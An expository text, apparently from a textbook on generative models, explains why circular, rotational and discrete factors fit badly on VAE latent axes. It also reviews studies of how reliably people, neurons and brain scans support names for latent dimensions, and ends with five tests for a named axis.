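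### A full turn does not fit on a line

Some factors do not fit on a straight axis because their values form a different shape, such as a circle. Suppose a latent axis records an object's angle from 0° to 360° as it makes a full turn. The images at 1° and 359° are almost identical, but their codes lie at opposite ends of the axis, so the encoder's output must jump somewhere between the two images.

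A continuous encoder with a single latent dimension cannot avoid the problem by arranging the angles more cleverly. Let $f(\theta)$ be the code for angle $\theta$, and compare opposite views by computing

$$h(\theta) = f(\theta) - f(\theta + 180^\circ).$$

Let $h$ be the code for the view at a given angle minus the code for the opposite view. Turning by 180° swaps the two views and reverses the sign of $h$, so if $h$ is continuous, it must be zero at some angle. The two opposite views at that angle have the same code. A single axis therefore cannot represent a full turn continuously and also give every angle a different code.

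Two dimensions are enough because the codes can form a ring. But a standard Gaussian prior fits a ring badly because its density is highest in the ring's empty middle. *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ordinary VAE may form a ring anyway, but that increasing the weight of the KL term eventually collapses the ring.

Under a standard Gaussian prior, a ring of radius 1.39 with noise of 0.2 in each dimension has a KL term of 3.22 nats. If the latent space were itself a circle with a uniform prior, recording the angle with the same precision would take only 2.35 nats. Van Hulst and colleagues build circular latent spaces, and others with different shapes, and report that on rotated digits these outperform the Gaussian version at every practical strength of the KL term. However, the designer has to know the right shape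 beforehand, and the method also fixes some known images at chosen positions, which is a form of supervision.

Another check is how many times the codes go around the circle. *Topological degree as a discrete diagnostic for disentanglement* (2024) proposes measuring this with a whole number, the degree. For a circle, the degree is the net number of times the code goes around while the factor goes around once, and it should be 1 or −1. It would be 2 or −2 in Kalinin's models of rotated 0s, 1s and 8s, where a full turn of the image took the code around the ring twice.

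### Rotations in three dimensions

An object that can turn in any direction needs a more complicated space. In the space of three-dimensional rotations, the loop that represents one full turn about a fixed axis cannot shrink to a point, as every closed loop in a flat space can. *Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding* (Falorsi, de Haan and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaces the Gaussian latent space with the space of rotations. Its encoder gives an average rotation, and the noise is a small extra rotation.

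Choosing the right latent space was not enough, because a network outputs ordinary numbers, which the encoder must convert into a rotation. Falorsi and colleagues compared four conversions. Only one, which adjusts two three-dimensional vectors to have length 1 and be at right angles, allows the whole encoder to be continuous. They tested plain autoencoders on artificial data by following 1,000 paths and looking for sudden jumps in the code. They found none with this conversion, but at least 99 per cent of the paths had jumps with the other three and with a flat three-dimensional code.

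They also trained VAEs on a million images of a cube with differently coloured faces and coloured spheres at its corners. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better). The rotation-shaped models all use the continuous conversion.

| Latent space and decoder | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, 3 dimensions | 140.7 |
| Gaussian, 10 dimensions | 64.0 |
| Gaussian, 30 dimensions | 55.7 |
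| Rotations, ordinary decoder | 123.6 |
| Rotations, decoder built around rotation | 46.9 |
| The same, without two extra loss terms | 235.2 |

The best model had the rotation-shaped latent space, but it also had a specialised decoder and two extra loss terms that the Gaussian models lacked. One of these terms used pairs of images known to show nearly the same orientation. With an ordinary decoder, the rotation-shaped space did only slightly better than a three-dimensional Gaussian and much worse than a ten-dimensional one. Without the extra terms, even the model with the specialised decoder did very badly. The right shape makes a continuous code possible, but training does not necessarily find such a code.

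The ten-dimensional Gaussian model reconstructed the cube fairly well, but its codes formed disconnected patches, and the cube's orientation jumped along some paths. So a good likelihood is not evidence that a latent space has the right shape.

### Rotated digits and symmetrical shapes

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, studied the simpler case of pictures that rotate in their own plane. They trained a plain VAE, a β-VAE and a variant from Burgess and colleagues on handwritten 4s, each shown in ten orientations 36° apart. In all three models, sweeping one latent dimension produced a range of orientations. This is consistent with the argument about circles, because a break in the code can fall in one of the 36° gaps without affecting any training image.

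With all ten digits, the same three methods failed. Information about rotation was spread over many latent dimensions, and a principal component analysis of the codes showed that it did not lie in any small set of directions either. Bouchacourt and colleagues then trained an autoencoder on pairs of images, gave it the angle between them, and reserved two latent dimensions for rotation. This worked for some digits but not others. On 2,000 random line shapes, the model often produced a stock shape instead of rotating the one it was given.

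Bouchacourt and colleagues trace the difficulty to symmetry. If an equilateral triangle with a tiny mark on one corner is turned by 120°, the picture looks almost the same as before, but a code that records orientation must move a third of the way around its circle. The encoder therefore has to jump between two nearly identical pictures, even though this time the latent space is a circle. They prove that no continuous encoder can separate such a transformation from everything else for *all possible images*, though a dataset with no nearly symmetrical images could avoid the problem. Their alternative is to let a rotation change the whole code in a fixed way instead of reserving a few dimensions for it, and this worked on the simple shapes.

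This theorem does not cover turning heads, because a turning head hides some of its parts, so one cannot undo the turn from the picture alone. The face map avoids the circle problem because Frey turns his head only part of the way, so his head angles form an interval, which fits on an axis. A map that shows his head turning smoothly from one side to the other is therefore no evidence that the method could handle a full turn. The code can still be discontinuous even when a continuous code is possible, as it was at the frontal view in the network that Kulkarni and colleagues trained to put head angle on an assigned dimension.

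### Digit class

Digit class does not fit well on an axis either, because it is discrete. Values on an axis are ordered, and between any two of them there are more values. The ten digits, as classes of shapes, have no natural order, and no class lies halfway between 3 and 4. An axis numbered from 0 to 9 would put 3 next to 4 because they are consecutive numbers, although a handwritten 3 looks more like an 8. Ordering the digits by appearance is more sensible, but each digit can have at most two neighbours on a line, and 3 resembles both 5 and 8, which also resemble other digits.

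A continuous plane can still separate the classes into regions, with blends or holes between them. (Falorsi and colleagues cite methods for training discrete latent variables, which would let a model record the class separately.)

The image-change metric can reveal these regions better than the coordinates do. In the model with one latent dimension and two training images, at −1 and +1, the step from $z = -0.25$ to $0.25$ crosses the border and covers 76 per cent of the difference between the two images. An equally long step from 0.5 to 1 covers less than 2 per cent. Arvanitidis and colleagues describe the same effect on a map of 0s and 1s. A code there looks closer to one across the border than to another from its own class, but the one from its own class is closer when distance is measured along the decoder's surface.

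## How well people can read latent dimensions

Most names for latent dimensions come from looking at a latent traversal, as "rotation" did for the face map. The pictures accurately show what the decoder generates along one line, but the name is meant to describe the whole dimension, so a wrong name can easily fit the pictures.

### What a row of faces can hide

Viewers tend to name the most visible change. In the linear model of the two-slider face, where turning changes the pixels three times as much as smiling, a 45-degree rotation leaves turning as the larger change on both sliders. Someone who goes by the size of the change would call both of them "rotation". Smiling becomes the larger change only on a slider within about 18 degrees of the smile direction. (People are good at noticing mouths, so they may do better than this pixel count suggests.)

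A traversal also shows only one setting of the other dimensions. In a model with ten dimensions, trying just three settings of each of the other nine would take 19,683 rows of pictures, but papers usually print a handful.

The starting point can matter even when every dimension is perfectly disentangled. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, built a dataset of curves, each the sum of a straight line and a wave:

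$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3\sin(z_4 t + z_5).$$

The five numbers are slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. If the amplitude $z_3$ is close to zero, moving the frequency slider changes almost nothing, and a viewer would call the frequency dimension inactive. If the frequency $z_4$ is low, the wave is nearly straight over the visible range, so raising its amplitude tilts the curve. A viewer might well name the amplitude slider "slope".

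A map of a two-dimensional latent space largely avoids this problem, because each row repeats the horizontal traversal at a different value of the vertical dimension. In the face map, readers can check whether the head turns the same way in every row. The textbook's word "mostly" may come from such a check, but the textbook does not explain the choice of name.

Researchers who publish a traversal also choose which training run to show. If training oriented the axes at random, a single run would land within 15 degrees of the factors one time in three, but the best of five runs would do so 87 per cent of the time. Researchers who claim that their axes line up with the factors have a strong reason to select such a run. Kingma and Welling had no obvious reason to do this, since they made no claim about the axes.

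### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

Ross and colleagues tested whether people understand a model's latent dimensions by asking them to match images. Participants saw two images from the same model, a fixed target and one they could change with a slider for each dimension, and tried to make the second match the target. A participant who had worked out that slider 3 set the size could adjust the size directly instead of by trial and error. A match required 90 per cent agreement on dSprites and the curves, and 75 per cent on MNIST digits. Participants could skip a target after 30 seconds of active trying, or 45 seconds for digits.

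For dSprites and the curves, 15 online participants per dataset each tried three models with five dimensions: a plain autoencoder, a plain VAE and a model whose sliders controlled the true factors. For MNIST, where the true factors are unknown, each model had its own group of 15 participants. The MNIST models included a β-TCVAE, a β-TCVAE trained with some labels to put digit identity on a separate selector, and InfoGAN, a generator that is not a VAE.

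| Dataset | Model | DCI | MIG | Targets matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| | Plain VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Curves | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| | Plain VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% |
| MNIST | Plain autoencoder | | | 38% |
| | Plain VAE | | | 40% |
| | InfoGAN | | | 51% |
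| | β-TCVAE | | | 62% |
| | β-TCVAE with digit selector | | | 73% |

Within each dataset that has scores, the models rank in the same order by success rate as by DCI and MIG, but the gaps between them differ in size. The plain VAE's MIG on dSprites is only 0.09, yet people matched half the targets with it. The two plain VAEs have the same DCI score, but participants rated the dSprites one much harder (6.2 out of 7, against 4.1). One tester who talked through the task was confused because two of the dSprites sliders moved the shape diagonally. Six models are too few to say how well the scores predict human performance in general.

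On handwritten digits, people did hardly better with the plain VAE than with the plain autoencoder. This is the closest comparison to the 2014 digit model. However, that model has only two dimensions, so people could find most targets by searching the plane with two sliders, even if the axes had no clear meaning.

The MNIST comparison excluded participants who matched none of their seven targets, which inflates the success rates of the models people found difficult. With ten-dimensional models, only 42 per cent of those who tried the autoencoder stayed in the analysis, compared with 88 per cent for the β-TCVAE with a digit selector. The reported success rates were 35 and 71 per cent. Counting the excluded participants as zeros would lower these rates to about 15 and 62 per cent.

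People might also succeed without understanding the dimensions if a model can generate only a few kinds of image, because there is less to search and random adjustments should work more often. Ross and colleagues concede that this may play some part, since the autoencoder reconstructed digits most accurately and the β-TCVAE least accurately. But the version with the digit selector reconstructed digits better than the ordinary β-TCVAE and was still easier to use, and the true-factor model of the curves can generate every curve in the dataset. Performance also improved most consistently over successive targets for the models that people said they understood.

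Another 60 participants, working from static pictures, guessed whether one hidden dimension of an image was low, medium or high. To help them, they had either traversals from five starting images or examples sorted by value. With neither kind of help did accuracy differ reliably between the autoencoder and the true factors. On the curves, people who used the sorted examples were right 81 per cent of the time with the autoencoder and 65 per cent with the true factors. The autoencoder's extreme examples looked so alike that participants could match them by eye without understanding what the dimension did. The true factors included rotation and phase, whose lowest and highest settings look nearly the same.

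This is fairly direct evidence against relying on printed traversals, but the static task also differed in other ways. For example, participants worked on one dimension at a time and got feedback only after each answer.

In a smaller study, ten students talked through the digit task and could type a name next to each slider. None of them found the autoencoder comprehensible, but at least four dimensions of its five-dimensional version got a name from at least one student, including "thickness" and "rotate". For one β-TCVAE dimension, students suggested "thickness", "closedness", "0-1" and "2-0". They agreed much more on the model with a digit selector, where several independently described the same slider as rotation or skew. One viewer's name is therefore weak evidence of what a dimension encodes, and agreement between independent viewers is somewhat stronger evidence.

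### Single dimensions and single neurons

Latent dimensions can also be compared with the responses of single neurons. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, used earlier recordings of 159 neurons in a face-selective brain area of two macaques, made while the animals looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs, using 40 values of β and ten random seeds for each, and kept the 51 models whose dimensions agreed best across runs.

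A separate regression for each neuron predicted its firing rate from all the latent dimensions and penalised unnecessary weights. The neuron's *alignment* is high if a single dimension has nearly all the weight. The score uses an entropy calculation like DCI's, with neurons in place of known factors.

The β-VAEs aligned with the neurons better than every alternative: plain VAEs, plain autoencoders, PCA, linear ICA, two face classifiers and a hand-built face model based on landmarks people placed on each photograph. They also matched the ceiling that Higgins and colleagues estimated by comparing small groups of the neurons with the whole population.

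The team also tested whether the axes themselves mattered by replacing the neurons' responses with random weighted averages of them, much as rotating the latent plane mixes two sliders. Alignment fell almost to the level of equally sparse random codes. So the β-VAE dimensions corresponded to individual neurons, not just to information spread across the population.

The comparison with plain VAEs is not entirely fair, because the team chose the β-VAEs for their disentangled axes and the plain VAEs for their lower bound. However, selection is unlikely to explain the link between agreement across runs and alignment with neurons, because the two had a correlation of 0.96 across all 400 β-VAEs and the relationship also held among models with the same β.

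The match covers only part of what the neurons encode. A single β-VAE dimension explained more than half as much variance as all 50 dimensions of the hand-built model for only about 10 per cent of the neurons. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that their models found only a subset of the dimensions needed to describe faces, which they attribute to the small dataset.

Matching a latent dimension to a neuron does not establish what the dimension represents, because neurons have no labels either. If both respond to a mixture of age and hair length, they can align perfectly, but "age" is still the wrong name for the dimension. The match does make it less likely that the axes are arbitrary. Both systems may follow the main ways in which faces vary, although the weaker result for PCA suggests that pixel variance alone is not enough to explain the match. The photographs showed frontal faces without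 strong expressions, so the study provides no evidence about head rotation or most of the expressions in the Frey Face images.

To test the names, Higgins and colleagues showed 300 people traversals of 11 dimensions, each applied to two different faces, and gave them 17 possible answers. The models were among the best disentangled of the 400, yet on average only 32 per cent of people chose the most popular answer, compared with about 12 per cent expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11 per cent for the least clear dimension to 70 per cent for the clearest. Some of the disagreement was between similar features, such as eye size and eye distance, but people also disagreed over whether the same dimension showed gender or hair length.

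### Named dimensions and brain scans

Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, trained a FactorVAE with 24 latent dimensions on CelebA and named the dimensions by looking at traversals. They agreed on names for 16, including "smile", "3D rotation" and "skin tone", and classed the other eight as entangled. Some of the names combined attributes, such as "lighting/face width". They also trained a plain VAE for comparison, in which every traversal changed several things at once.

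Soulos and Isik then used brain scans of four people who had each seen about 8,000 faces. They used linear regression to predict the activity at each point of the brain from the 24 dimensions, and tested how well each dimension predicted responses to 20 new faces. The "smile" and "skin tone" dimensions predicted activity in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. Two dimensions named for lighting and image tone predicted activity in a face region closer to the back of the brain.

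These predictions show that the dimensions are useful, but they do not test the names, since a dimension that mixed smiling with head tilt might predict the same activity. Soulos and Isik came closer to testing the names in a second analysis. They sorted the named dimensions into eight that should help to identify a person, such as skin tone and face width, and eight that should not, such as lighting and smile. They then used brain activity to identify which of the 20 faces a person had been looking at, with one group of dimensions at a time. The first group gave the best accuracy, almost equal to that of all 24 dimensions together, and the second gave the worst. If the "lighting" and "smile" dimensions had carried a lot of information about identity, the second group should have done better. The analysis tests the names only as groups, so one wrong name among eight could easily go unnoticed.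 Checking the "smile" dimension against CelebA's labels for smiling would be a more direct test.

Researchers can also choose a dimension's name before training. Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, do this for scientific data such as galaxy catalogues, where some of the physical quantities have already been measured. For each image, the prior of an assigned dimension is a narrow Gaussian centred on the measured value, and extra penalties discourage other dimensions from encoding the same quantity. The remaining dimensions may stay entangled. The name of an assigned dimension is therefore based on a measurement, but the method cannot discover a factor that nobody has measured.

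### Dimensions that swap places

Repeating a training run shows whether an axis is stable, but dimension 2 in one run may be dimension 5 in the next. Averaging the runs dimension by dimension would then mix unrelated things. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, propose to line up the dimensions first:

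1. In each run, move one dimension at a time and record how much every pixel varies. This gives each dimension a profile, which is in effect a picture of where it acts.
2. Set aside the dimensions whose KL term is close to zero.
3. Take the run with the most remaining dimensions as the reference.
4. Find the two profiles, one from the reference and one from another run, with the highest correlation. Pair them, remove both, and repeat until no correlation exceeds a threshold.

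The profiles ignore direction, so a dimension that runs backwards in one run causes no trouble. Lang and colleagues then average the aligned profiles and compute a separation score that needs no known factors. For two dimensions with profiles $A_1$ and $A_2$, its core is

$$\frac{\sum_i |A_{1i}-A_{2i}|}{\sum_i (A_{1i}+A_{2i})},$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels. Two further terms lower the score if the dimensions leave many pixels unaffected or if one dimension does nearly all the work.

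Suppose an image has two pixels and each factor changes one of them, giving the profiles $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$. The score is a perfect 1. Rotating the codes by 45 degrees gives both dimensions the profile $(2,2)$, and the score correctly drops to 0.

The score can also rank the wrong axes above the true factors. In a two-pixel image, for example, the first factor might brighten both pixels, while the second brightens the left pixel and darkens the right one by the same amount. Both profiles are then $(1,1)$, so the true factors score 0. After a 45-degree rotation, each dimension changes only one pixel, and the wrong axes score 1. The score measures whether dimensions act on different pixels, but turning and smiling act on many of the same ones. Lang and colleagues themselves describe it as a non-causal stand-in for disentanglement.

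On two artificial datasets with known factors, they report that the new score rises and falls with the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores. The match is only rough on the smaller dataset, where β-VAE came last of six models by the new score but third by the FactorVAE score. On real images, all the scores were low. Plain VAEs scored 0.08 on MNIST and 0.03 on CelebA. The best model, which combines the penalties of β-VAE and FactorVAE with a target for the KL term, scored 0.18 and 0.12. Because the factors of a face overlap so much, it is hard to tell how far bad axes explain the low scores.

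Even without the score, the alignment step would let someone compare face maps from several seeds without being misled by swapped axes. It would not undo a rotation, so if each seed mixed turning and smiling differently, the profiles would match poorly or the average would blur them together.

### Tests for a named axis

A claim that dimension 2 of the face model represents expression should pass five tests, most of which need little more than the original video and an afternoon of labelling.

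1. Encode labelled images. Someone would measure head angle and, say, the width of the mouth in a few hundred frames, then run those frames through the encoder. Dimension 2 should predict mouth width well and head angle badly, and dimension 1 should not predict mouth width. Kingma and Welling did not do this.

2. Hold other factors fixed. If Frey smiled mostly in certain poses, dimension 2 could predict his smile merely by tracking the pose. Among frames with the same head angle, dimension 2 should still follow the expression, and among frames with the same expression it should stay put as the head turns. The 2014 paper has no such comparison.

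3. Vary the starting image. Moving dimension 2 should change the expression in the same way whether the head faces left, right or forward. The face map partly shows this from column to column, but Kingma and Welling did not measure the changes.

4. Repeat over seeds. After allowing for swaps and reversals, other runs should also have a dimension that passes the first three tests. The paper prints one map per dataset.

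5. Compare with principal components. If the second principal component of the frames shows the same change, the name may still be right, but a linear method from long before 2014 would have found the same axis. Kingma and Welling mention PCA in their discussion of related work, as a special case of a linear model with Gaussian noise, but do not compare its axes with those of the face map.
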